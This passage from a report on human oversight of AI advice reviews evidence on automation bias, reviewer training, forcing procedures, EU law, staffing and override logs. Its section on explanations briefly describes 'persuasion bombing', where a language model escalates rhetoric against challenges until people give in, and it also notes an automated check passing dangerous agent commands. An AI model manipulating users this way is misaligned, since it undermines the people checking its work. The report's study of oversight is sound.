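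Screening could also make each remaining prompt more worth reading, because a larger share would involve dangerous requests. The software must send the reviewer few harmless requests, and it must recognise the dangerous ones, because the reviewer can't stop an action that the software has wrongly allowed. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that constant approvals don't keep people safe, but points to the 11 percent of dangerous commands that Anthropic's check let through. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm, which limits the damage even if nobody notices the mistake.

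Good screening does not guarantee good decisions afterwards, either. Yan's automated reviewer referred all seven unrequested actions to people, who decided on ten prompts instead of 18. They still approved those seven actions 46 percent of the time, no better than people who had to decide on every action one by one. The prompts described each action but gave no indication that it went beyond the task, so people may not have known why the prompts appeared.

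On this evidence, screening is the better choice for a long series of small technical actions, where people catch little and soon stop looking. The case for having people review larger decisions is more tentative, because it rests mainly on users' willingness to reject plans. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Reviewers who see only those changes will be less tired by repeated prompts, but they will also get less regular practice with the system they must judge.

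## Which training and review procedures improve checking?

Sending reviewers fewer requests saves their attention for the ones that matter, but they still have to judge those correctly. Organisations try to improve that judgement by training reviewers or by changing what they see and when.

### Training

A reviewer who knows how an AI tends to fail should check more closely where it is likely to be wrong. Some encouraging evidence comes from the US Military Academy at West Point, which teaches all its cadets about AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn et al.) compared 236 cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries. To make the groups similar, the public sample included only people who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

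Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. They had seven or ten seconds for each of ten aircraft, some of them partly hidden. After most answers they received advice from a supposed AI or a supposed human analyst, and could then change their minds. The advice was right or wrong at random. The main analysis covers AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

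Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of these rounds, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. These percentages appear to include rounds in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and experience of AI. By either measure, cadets made this error less than half as often as the public.

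The researchers also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of rounds and the public in 45.1 percent, and conclude that the cadets were no less prone to algorithm aversion than the public. The cadets' figure is hard to interpret. It is based on 516 rounds, close to the total number of easier rounds in which cadets would have received any AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524), so it seems to include rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who was right, received matching advice and kept the same answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

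The cadets paid more attention than the public to how well tested their adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when they described it as still in testing. The public changed their answers about equally often with either description. Asking about testing is a good habit, but it could not improve accuracy here because both kinds of adviser were equally likely to be right.

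These results do not show that West Point's training caused the difference, because people were not randomly assigned to attend West Point. The cadets had chosen a military career and could expect to use such systems in combat. They had also identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52 percent for the public, which is little better than guessing. People who can tell the aircraft apart need advice less. Statistical adjustment can account for practice scores, but not for motivation or anything else the researchers did not measure. The public also took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was much more familiar. To test the training's effect properly, researchers would randomly assign half of the cadets to take the AI classes before the exercise and half after it.

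*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers practise on cases where the AI is known to be wrong. This is plausible, but few randomised studies have tested it. In Skitka's flight simulation, a briefing on the two ways the aid could fail led people to follow about a third fewer wrong instructions, but did not reduce the number of unannounced events they missed. People may learn more from seeing an AI make mistakes than from a briefing that only describes them.

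### Feedback and the biased dot counter

*Advised by an Algorithm* (Biermann, Horton and Walter, 2025) reports the closest thing to a randomised test of exposure to an AI's mistakes. In the experiment, 1,263 online participants estimated the number of dots in 16 images, each with roughly 900 to 3,100 dots. They made a guess, saw an algorithm's estimate and guessed again. The algorithm counted the dots in three small areas near the edges and scaled up the result. Because the dots were denser in the middle, its estimates were consistently too low.

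Some participants learned the correct number after each round. Others saw which areas the algorithm had counted and read how it worked. A third group got both kinds of help, and a fourth got neither. The table compares the first three groups with the fourth:

| Help received | Reliance on the algorithm | Accuracy of final guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer after each round | Lower | Better |
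| Explanation of the algorithm | Lower still | No better, possibly worse |
| Both | Lowest | About the same |

The explanation rightly led participants to distrust a biased algorithm, but the algorithm was still more accurate than unaided participants in 14 of the 16 rounds. Suppose an image has 2,000 dots, the algorithm estimates 1,400 and a participant first guesses 900. If the participant learns that the algorithm misses the crowded middle, they should go above 1,400. If they just stop trusting it and stay near 900, they end up further from the truth than the algorithm. Biermann and colleagues found no sign that participants treated the algorithm's estimate as a minimum.

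*Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023), a policy brief on the experiment, concludes that recognising bad advice and correcting it are separate skills. *Algorithmic Advice as a Credence Good* (2022), the original version of the research, reported that the explanation made people's decisions worse. The harm shrank considerably when the researchers left out implausibly low guesses, so in 2025 they claimed only that the explanation did not help.

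Feedback improved accuracy, but perhaps by giving people a reference point for the next image rather than by teaching them about the algorithm. A participant who has just learned that an image contained 2,000 dots can judge whether the next one seems to have more or fewer, without considering the algorithm. Doctors and loan officers can't do this, because knowing the correct answer in one case is little help with the next. The nurses and physicians in Choudhury and colleagues' experiment also got feedback after every case, with little apparent benefit.

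Another 302 participants in the dot experiment received both the explanation and the correct answers. In every second image they saw, the dots were evenly spread, so the algorithm's estimate was accurate. Their final guesses were closer to the algorithm's estimates on these images than on the others. Biermann and colleagues take this as some evidence that people can learn when to rely on an algorithm. But anyone who guessed well would be closer to an accurate estimate than to a biased one, even if they ignored the algorithm.

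Walter recommends feedback when the task, the algorithm and the reviewer stay the same. Feedback also requires someone to learn the right answer reasonably soon. A radiology department could use old scans with known outcomes, but an employer never learns how a rejected applicant would have performed.

### Explanations that persuade

The explanation in the dot experiment described how the algorithm worked, whereas language models usually give a fluent argument for their answer. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested such arguments with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with social aims. The researchers asked 228 people, including 72 experts, to screen 48 real global health proposals. Depending on the condition, screeners worked alone, saw a pass-or-fail recommendation from the language model GPT-4, or saw the recommendation with a written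 rationale.

Screeners who saw GPT-4's recommendations were nine percentage points more likely to reject a proposal than those working alone. Adding a rationale made no difference when GPT-4 recommended rejection on factual grounds, but when the grounds were a matter of opinion, screeners followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if it came with a rationale. Experts were affected as much as the others.

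To find out whether the extra compliance led to worse decisions, the researchers compared the decisions with an expert panel's verdicts. Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that, in the latest version of the study, recommendations improved decisions only when they came without rationales. People who read the rationales were less likely to override a wrong recommendation, and they turned down more proposals that the panel would have advanced.

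Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* reports that screeners agreed with GPT-4 about 75 percent of the time when they saw its recommendation, with or without a rationale, and 54 percent of the time when they could not see it. The rationale seems to have changed which recommendations people followed more than how many. An earlier conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), found that people did better with either form of AI help than with none. The rationale added nothing in either version, but it is less certain that it wiped out the whole benefit of the recommendation. Nobody knows which proposals would have succeeded, so a "wrong" rejection here means one that a panel of four experts disagreed with.

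*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) used questions with known answers. Its 320 participants predicted whether a student had passed a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. All saw a language model's prediction, which was right roughly 70 percent of the time. Some also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

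People who saw the neutral explanation followed the AI more often than people who saw only the prediction, but were no more accurate. In an exploratory analysis, much of the increase came from cases in which the AI was wrong, which may explain why accuracy did not improve. More persuasive wording did not increase reliance further, and the extremely persuasive explanations slowed people down.

People may also read the explanation instead of looking at the evidence. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) describes an eye-tracking study of people who used AI advice to plan nurses' shifts. When the advice came with an explanation, they looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they had to judge. They accepted about as much advice as before, so the change did no measurable harm.

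Questioning a chatbot about its answer can make people worse at checking it. In an MIT Sloan article, Steven Randazzo, a visiting researcher at Harvard, described "persuasion bombing", in which a language model responds to challenges with escalating rhetoric until the person gives in. The article recommends checking facts outside the chat.

### Evidence that people can check

Explanations can help when they make checking easier than doing the task. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only under that condition. By contrast, Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an earlier experiment in which people could check an AI's summary of a passage by studying its explanation or by reading the passage themselves. Both took about the same effort, and people tended to accept the summary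 without doing either.

A citation can make checking much quicker. The links in the court assistant, for example, saved law students from searching the whole file, although nobody tested the assistant without them. Each link led to a document the AI had not written, which is the important difference from a rationale.

One weakness of citations is that the AI chooses them. An accurate quotation from page 12 can support the wrong conclusion if page 40 contradicts it, and a reviewer who only follows the links will never see page 40. Citations should therefore be more useful for catching claims the file does not support than for catching omissions.

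### Deciding first

Another way to make people look at the evidence is to hold back the AI's answer until they have formed their own. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two related procedures, calling all three cognitive forcing. Online participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested a replacement, but in a quarter of the meals it failed to recognise which ingredient to remove.

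In one forcing procedure, participants answered first and could then revise their answer. In another, they had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion, and in the third they waited 30 seconds for it. Two comparison groups saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, one of them with a warning when the AI was unsure. The results below cover the choice of which ingredient to remove:

| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
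|---|---|---|---|
| Right on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | does not apply | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance but recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice, since people with no AI were right on 49 percent of the same meals. It also did not change overall accuracy. The averages imply that people in the forcing groups were right about 67 percent of the time when the AI was right, compared with about 72 percent in the explanation groups. That gap could be due to chance, but it would explain why catching more errors did not raise overall accuracy. The three forcing procedures did not differ significantly, so the experiment is better evidence for slowing people down in general than for having them decide first.

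In Swaroop and colleagues' alien experiment, hurried participants followed bad advice less often if they answered first, which offers some further support for answering first. But the procedure brought no benefit in the heart-sound experiment. *AI Watchdog* also cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing procedures did not reduce the AI's influence on judgements about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The forcing procedures failed particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

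These failures suggest that deciding first helps only when people have a reasonably good answer of their own and some reason to defend it. Nearly half of the unaided participants could spot the right ingredient in the meals the AI got wrong. Predicting violence is much harder, and an unsure reviewer has little reason to resist a confident AI recommendation. The heart-sound participants had good first answers, but the AI's stated accuracy gave them reason to doubt themselves. The dermatologists, by contrast, stuck to their first answers too firmly.

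Deciding first also takes time, because the reviewer has to do the whole task before the AI can help. *DOCUEVAL* (2025) describes a document evaluation tool designed to work this way. Reviewers complete their own evaluation, then see it beside the AI's, with the differences highlighted and excerpts from the document supporting each of the AI's conclusions. The design combines two sensible remedies, but its developers present it mainly as a way to prevent over-reliance and do not claim that it has been proven to do so. An organisation without time to do this for every case could require it for a random sample, which would also show how often its reviewers and the AI disagree.

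Reviewers may also resist the procedure. Participants in the meal experiment rated the forcing designs as more complex than the plain explanations. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes this as a general trade-off, since the procedures that most reduce over-reliance often frustrate people.

### Signals that direct attention

An AI can also flag a decision as important without recommending an answer. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues at INSEAD, Wharton and the University of Pennsylvania tested this with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, including 36 with master titles. Players completed whole games under three conditions. In some games, an AI revealed the best move at certain critical moments (an "action signal"). In others, it marked the same moments as critical but recommended nothing (an "attention signal"). In the rest, players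 had no help.

Action signals led to the best immediate moves, but players then made more mistakes and took longer to decide on the moves that followed. Attention signals improved the immediate move less, but players also played better afterwards. Both kinds of help were better than none. Attention signals gave expert players more than 70 percent of the benefit of action signals, but helped weaker players less, since knowing that a position is critical is of little use to someone who can't work out why.

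The researchers suggest that action signals interrupted players' thinking and reduced their effort. INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* quotes one participant: "I got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating." Another possible explanation draws on *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, in which Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues point out that the best move for a strong program assumes equally strong moves afterwards, which a person may not find. Even a hard-working player could therefore follow such a recommendation and not know how to continue, just as a junior doctor might struggle to manage a treatment that only a specialist would have chosen.

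The AI's advice in the chess experiment was highly accurate and the researchers planted no mistakes, so the experiment did not test error detection and is only indirectly relevant to oversight. An attention signal gives the reviewer no answer to copy, so it can't cause the usual error of commission. It can still cause errors of omission if people relax whenever no signal appears, as the most skilled mammogram readers may have done. People also need time to think about an attention signal, so Poulidis and colleagues prefer action signals in emergencies, such as warning a pilot of a collision, if the advice is reliable.

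### Choosing between the remedies

Adding more remedies does not always improve checking. In the dot experiment, feedback alone helped, but the benefit disappeared when participants also received the explanation. Organisations should therefore test any combination of remedies before relying on it, using deliberately planted errors and enough correct recommendations to measure false alarms. Feedback and checkable citations look the most promising for routine work. Having reviewers decide before they see the AI's recommendation is worthwhile mainly where they are skilled and a missed error would be serious.

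| Remedy | Evidence for it | Cost in time | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching people how the AI fails | A briefing cut wrong instructions followed in a flight simulation by a third | One session | Did not reduce missed events; the West Point comparison can't show cause |
| Feedback on past decisions | Improved estimates in the dot experiment | Little per case, but someone must establish the right answer | Nurses and physicians still accepted half of the wrong advice |
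| Explaining how the AI works | Reduced reliance on a biased algorithm | Reading time | Estimates did not improve |
| Written rationales | Increased compliance, not accuracy | Reading time | Fewer useful overrides and more wrong rejections |
| Citations to the source | Law students with a citing assistant were more accurate than those alone | Saved about a quarter of review time | Untested apart from the rest of the assistant; can leave out contrary passages |
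| Deciding first and other forcing | Wrong advice followed 48% of the time instead of 64% | A full unaided judgement, or a 30-second wait | No gain in overall accuracy; no benefit for heart sounds or psychiatric risk |
| Attention signals | Better chess moves at the signal and afterwards | Extra thought at each signal | Less useful to novices; people may overlook whatever is unmarked |

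## What must an institution provide for oversight to work?

Training and good screen design do little for a reviewer who has two minutes per case, or whose manager objects to overrides. The institution controls the workload, the rules on overriding and what happens after a mistake. European law sets some requirements but leaves most of the detail to institutions.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act gives separate duties to providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which use them. Its oversight rules cover "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because of its purpose, such as hiring or credit scoring, or because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

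The EU AI Act's *Article 14*, in the current text on the European Commission's website, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret the system's output, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watch list, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities.

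According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and support them. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

As of December 2026, neither article applies. The rules for uses such as hiring and credit were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that year. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for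 high-risk systems, on quality management.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), already applies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based "solely" on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

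Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't define "solely". An organisation therefore has a reason to add a reviewer who does very little, because it can then argue that the decision was not solely automated. British law, which inherited the GDPR, now defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement" (*Automated individual decision-making*). Organisations and courts must still decide how much involvement is meaningful.

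The EU's Article 22 may also change. The European Commission proposed amending it, but an early draft from the Council, which represents member governments, dropped the idea, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed negotiating position on 21 October 2026, so the final wording is not yet settled.

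Neither article of the AI Act specifies how long a reviewer should have per case or what share of wrong recommendations reviewers should catch. Article 26 explicitly leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. It requires authority to override but does not explain what that authority means when managers dislike overrides. The duty to keep people aware of automation bias is also weak protection, since ordering people to verify every instruction made no significant difference in Skitka's flight simulation.

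### Turning a caseload into hours

An institution can work out whether it has provided enough time for oversight. Suppose a welfare office receives 1,200 AI recommendations a week, and a proper review takes ten minutes, including two to open the file and record the decision. The office needs 200 hours of review a week. After meetings, training and phone calls, each reviewer has 25 hours a week for this work, so the office needs eight reviewers. If they refer 5 percent of cases to a senior colleague who spends 25 minutes on each, those 60 cases take another 25 hours, and the office needs a ninth person.

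If the number of cases doubles and the staff stays the same size, each case gets five minutes instead of ten. Opening the file and recording the decision still take two minutes, so the time for checking falls from eight minutes to three. The senior colleague now has 120 referrals and 12.5 minutes for each. Reviewers who see referrals piling up may stop making them.

The office could review everything faster, review only half the cases, or hire more people. To compare these options, suppose 5 percent of recommendations are wrong, and reviewers catch 80 percent of errors with eight minutes of checking but 50 percent with three:

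| Situation | Minutes of checking per reviewed case | Staff | Wrong recommendations caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original volume | 8 | 9 | 48 of 60 |
| Double volume, review everything faster | 3 | 9 | 60 of 120 |
| Double volume, review a random half | 8 | 9 | 48 of 120 |
| Double volume, double the staff | 8 | 18 | 96 of 120 |

With these figures, reviewing every case quickly catches more errors than reviewing a random half carefully. Careful review of half would catch more if the hit rate at three minutes fell below 40 percent, half the rate at eight minutes. The office could also choose which half to review. If that half contained three-quarters of the errors, reviewers would catch 72 errors, but the office would need a reliable way to identify doubtful cases. The table leaves out false alarms, which may become more common when people rush.

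The hit rates here are invented. An institution would have to measure its own by giving reviewers cases with planted errors and varying the time allowed. Results will vary with the task. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) gives the example of an AI that labels photographs. Checking that a photograph shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether it shows a driving offence.

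The EDPS points out that sample reviews usually happen after decisions have taken effect, and that errors in cases outside the sample may never be found. It recommends reviewing a larger share of high-risk or uncertain cases, and making the sample varied enough to reveal errors that affect one group more than others.

Performance targets can leave reviewers with less time than the staffing plan allows. If an office budgets ten minutes per case but expects 12 cases an hour, its reviewers have only five minutes for each. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, software compared tax records with the incomes that welfare recipients had reported, and the differences often led to debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but many processed them without a proper check. According to the EDPS, the staff had the power and knowledge to override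 the system, but internal policies and targets prioritized the number of notices over their accuracy.

### Permission to change the advice

Reviewers need permission to change recommendations, but they also need to know which ones to change. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) gave only some participants this permission. The 292 participants, mostly students at a technical university in Zurich, predicted how American pupils had ranked in a national maths test. They saw nine facts about each pupil, such as the family's social status and the pupil's favourite subject.

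Participants chose whether to receive estimates from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers selected human estimates almost identical to the model's and told participants that the two sources were equally accurate on average. Of the participants, 108 had to submit the estimate unchanged, while 184 could adjust it as much as they liked.

| | Could not adjust | Could adjust |
|---|---|---|
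| Chose the model over the person | 66% | 73% |
| Average error, in percentiles | 17.4 | 18.0 |
| Confidence in their predictions, out of 100 | 41 | 48 |

Letting people adjust the model's estimates made the model more popular and people more confident, but it made their predictions slightly worse, adding 0.6 percentiles of error. That increase is small. It is more worrying that participants adjusted the worst estimates slightly less often than the others, and by less. They adjusted 60 percent of the worst quarter of estimates, which were at least 26 percentiles off, and 64 percent of the rest. When they did adjust an estimate, they moved the worst ones by 9.6 percentiles on average and the others by 11.3.

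Participants had little chance of doing better because they had no facts that the model lacked, got no feedback, and were judging pupils in a foreign school system. The result is therefore a poor guide to what a doctor does after examining a patient. Authority to override the model is more useful when reviewers have their own evidence, as the child-welfare screeners in Pennsylvania did.

The experiment also found that people were more willing to use the model when they could adjust it, so institutions might like human review even when it does not improve decisions. If staff accept a new system more readily after an organisation adds a reviewer, their acceptance does not show whether the reviewer catches errors.

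### Guidance and escalation

In the Joint Research Centre's interviews, professionals who put their company's interests above fairness also wanted clearer guidance on when to override. The EDPS notes that these interests could outweigh fairness even when they were not explicit. A bank that wants loan officers to correct unfair recommendations therefore has to tell them to do so even when it costs the bank money. The EDPS also recommends telling reviewers whether to watch more closely for false positives or false negatives, and giving them criteria for cases with no clear right answer.

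A reviewer who is unsure whether to accept or override an AI recommendation needs to be able to escalate the case, which means passing it to a colleague with more time, expertise or authority. Demand for this can be high. In the intensive care simulation, junior doctors wanted a second opinion in 70 percent of cases.

An institution can require a second person for every critical decision, which the EDPS calls the "four-eyes principle". The second person can check the first one's decision, or each can judge the case without knowing the other's opinion. Separate judgements prevent the first opinion from influencing the second, but they require two full reviews.

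The effect of a second reviewer depends on who can block a recommendation. Suppose two reviewers each reject 80 percent of wrong recommendations and 20 percent of correct ones, and their mistakes are unrelated. If either can block a recommendation, they stop 96 percent of the wrong ones and 36 percent of the correct ones. If both must agree to block one, they stop 64 percent of the wrong ones and 4 percent of the correct ones. The AI Act's rule on biometric identification lets either person block a match, which makes sense when a false match could lead to an arrest. In practice, two people with the same training and evidence will often miss the same errors. Adding a crew member made no significant difference in Skitka's simulation.

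Reviewers can't solve some problems without authority over the whole system. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades in England, and about 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. When a fault affects thousands of cases, correcting them one by one is slow and leaves many people with the wrong result. An institution should name someone who can suspend the system, and reviewers should be able to reach that person quickly.

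### Protecting and recording overrides

Reviewers may have formal authority to override a recommendation but be afraid to use it. The EDPS observes that they may hold back in case the recommendation later proves correct. A reviewer who accepts a wrong recommendation can point to the system, but one who overrides a correct recommendation has to defend the decision alone.

Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 70 percent chance that a recommendation is wrong. If wrongly overriding and wrongly accepting it would do equal harm, the reviewer should override it. But if the reviewer expects a penalty three times as large for a mistaken override as for a mistaken acceptance, overriding carries an expected penalty of 0.9 (0.3 × 3) and accepting carries one of 0.7 (0.7 × 1). A self-interested reviewer would therefore accept the recommendation, and would override it only if more than 75 percent sure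 that it was wrong.

Institutions can reduce reviewers' fear of overriding the AI by promising not to punish reasonable overrides that turn out to be wrong, since even good reviewers will make some. Managers should judge an override by the evidence available at the time, which they can do only if someone recorded it.

An override log should record the AI's recommendation, the reviewer's decision and reasons, the time taken and, eventually, the outcome. Article 26 of the AI Act only requires deployers to keep the logs that the system generates automatically, and these may not include the reviewer's reasons. The minimum retention period of six months can also be too short, because a borrower may default years after a loan officer approves the loan.

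An external audit cited by the EDPS found that police officers using VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence, followed its recommendations in 95 percent of cases. That figure alone doesn't show whether the officers checked the recommendations, but reasons, review times and outcomes would help an auditor find out.

A log can discourage overrides if reviewers have to write a justification only when they reject a recommendation, because accepting it then saves time. An institution could avoid this by also asking for reasons in a random sample of accepted cases. It should also not rank staff by how often they override, since that would give reviewers an incentive to aim for a particular rate. Reading the reasons is more useful, because several overrides for the same reason may point to a fault in the system.

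### Does accountability improve checking?

People who are responsible for a task are accountable only if they must also explain and justify their decisions. The best evidence that accountability can reduce automation bias comes from *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), which found that people made fewer errors of omission and commission when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

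But professional pilots in the same research programme did no better when the researchers made them more accountable, though those who felt accountable checked more. Pilots may already feel accountable because mistakes in their normal work can kill people, so an experimenter's instructions may add little.

A hiring experiment compared an appeal to responsibility with a warning about errors. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to act as human resources professionals. For each of two jobs, head of marketing and branch manager of a psychosocial facility, participants had up to ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants, using a dashboard that rated every applicant's suitability.

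The researchers planted three errors in each task. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it did not recognise the academic title "Magister". Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' detailed pages. Software recorded the participants' clicks, the pages they visited and the time they spent there.

Everyone received basic instructions. One group also learned how the AI had produced the ratings, that similar systems had made errors, and that it was essential to check all the relevant information. Another group read that Article 22 of the GDPR required them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

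Participants who were warned about errors checked more than those given only basic instructions, and rated their own decisions more highly. Participants who were told about their responsibility did not check more. Across all participants, those who checked more also chose more suitable applicants, but this does not prove that the warning improved anyone's choices, because more conscientious people may both check more and choose better.

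The responsibility instructions, as described in *Check the box!*, did not mention that the dashboard could be wrong. Participants who received them had a duty to check but no particular reason to expect a mistake, whereas the other group had been told about errors. They may also have seen the promised questions about their reasoning as a formality. With about 31 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of responsibility, so it does not overturn the earlier finding by Skitka and her colleagues.

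Institutions should combine the two approaches by showing reviewers how the system fails and then holding them accountable for the accuracy of their checks. No group in the hiring experiment received both messages, so it didn't test this combination. Institutions should also be careful about what they hold people accountable for. Robodebt's staff faced pressure to process notices, and that kind of accountability encourages people to check less.

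### Blame without control

Accountability can also be unfair. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people who supervise automated systems can become "moral crumple zones". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, these people can absorb the blame for a failure and protect the technology's reputation, even when they had little control over what happened.

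Elish's examples include Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disengaged. The pilots suddenly had to fly the aircraft by hand, became confused and did not recover from a stall. They had formal control of the aircraft, but the EDPS notes that they lacked adequate training for this situation.

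A more recent case is harder to judge. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was reportedly watching a television show on a phone. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, found that the distraction had kept the driver from reacting in time, but also that Uber had not done enough to ensure that drivers paid attention. Prosecutors charged the driver and not the company. The driver had a clear duty to watch the road, so the case was not pure scapegoating. But Uber had assigned one person to watch a car that usually drove itself, a task that long experience with automation had shown people do badly.

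Elish's objection is strongest when the institution has denied the reviewer time, information or authority. A clerk with three minutes to read a 50-page file can't reasonably promise to find every error in it. Holding the clerk responsible for every missed error would protect the managers more than the people in the files. The EDPS recommends investigating the whole arrangement after a failure. If an operator misses a critical alert, for example, investigators should ask why the system produced more alerts than the operator could handle.

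Institutions can avoid some of this unfairness by dividing responsibility in advance. The framework by Gaube and colleagues requires explicit assignments and separates oversight into three layers. In a hospital, they might look like this:

| Layer | Who does it | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | A radiologist reading one patient's scan | Correct or reject the AI's output before it causes harm |
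| Systemic | A developer or safety officer tracking results over many patients | Retrain the AI or change how staff use it |
| Compliance | A compliance officer | Enforce regulations and contracts, for example by requiring retraining |

This division would have helped with a failure like the heart-sound AI's deterioration. It would be unfair to blame an individual doctor for missing the decline, but the institution could reasonably ask the safety officer, who sees results from many patients, why nobody had acted on it.

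Dividing the work creates a risk that each person will assume someone else is dealing with a problem. Gaube and colleagues therefore include communication between the layers in the design. A radiologist who keeps seeing the same mistake needs a way to report it, and the safety officer needs the power to act on the report.

The EDPS recommends regular external audits that examine both the technology and the reviewers' workload, training and reliance on it. It also describes the legal scholar Johann Laux's proposal for "institutionalised distrust", which treats human reviewers as fallible and possibly biased. Under his proposal, institutions would rotate auditors, publish tests of how well oversight works, and let affected people challenge decisions in court. The EDPS adds that such safeguards may fail if the organisation's own norms are biased.

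### Must an institution prove that review works?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that governments should stop assuming that human oversight works. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that people often cannot do what the policies expect of them, and that the promise of human oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms.

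Green would require an agency that wants to use an algorithm to justify using it at all and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only if it won approval. This goes further than Articles 14 and 26, which require institutions to arrange oversight but don't require deployers to publish evidence that their reviewers catch errors.

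One reply is that imperfect review may be better than none. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. Reviewers catch only 20 of the errors, or 40 percent, and wrongly reject ten correct recommendations. The number of mistakes still falls from 50 to 40. If the agency removed the reviewers for failing to meet some standard, ten more people would get the wrong decision.

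This reply assumes that the agency would use the same AI with or without reviewers. Suppose it chooses a cheaper system that makes 100 errors because it expects the reviewers to deal with them. With the same hit and false alarm rates, they would catch 40 and wrongly reject about nine correct recommendations, leaving about 69 errors. The better system would have made 50 without any review. The reviewers reduce errors in every batch of cases, but the public is worse off because the agency relied on them when it chose the cheaper system.

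We also can't assume that some review is better than none, since participants in Sele and Chugunova's experiment made predictions slightly worse. Green's position is therefore stronger when an agency is deciding whether to adopt a system, because it can still choose a better one or none at all. Once a system is running, removing weak reviewers may do harm while the agency gathers evidence. The agency could keep them in the meantime if they prevent more harm than they cause and it does not use them to justify an otherwise unacceptable system. For new systems, the EDPS similarly recommends public evaluation and approval before deployment and opposes using human reviewers to excuse serious flaws.

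Green's demand for evidence should not eliminate a person's right to ask for a human decision. Someone who contests a refusal under Article 22 can explain that a record is out of date or that the system has confused them with somebody else. The reviewer then has information that the AI did not use and no longer has to find the error without help, but the institution still has to provide the time to investigate and the authority to change the result.

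## How far do results from exercises carry over to real work?

Green wants agencies to show that human oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. Most of the evidence they could offer comes from exercises, which differ from real jobs in ways that can make reviewers look better or worse than they are.

### Where exercises and jobs differ

| In a typical exercise | In a typical job | Likely effect on the measured hit rate |
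|---|---|---|
| Participants know that someone is testing them | Nobody is watching most decisions | Too high |
| A fifth to a half of recommendations are wrong | Errors may be rare | Too high |
| Many errors are blatant | Many errors are plausible | Too high |
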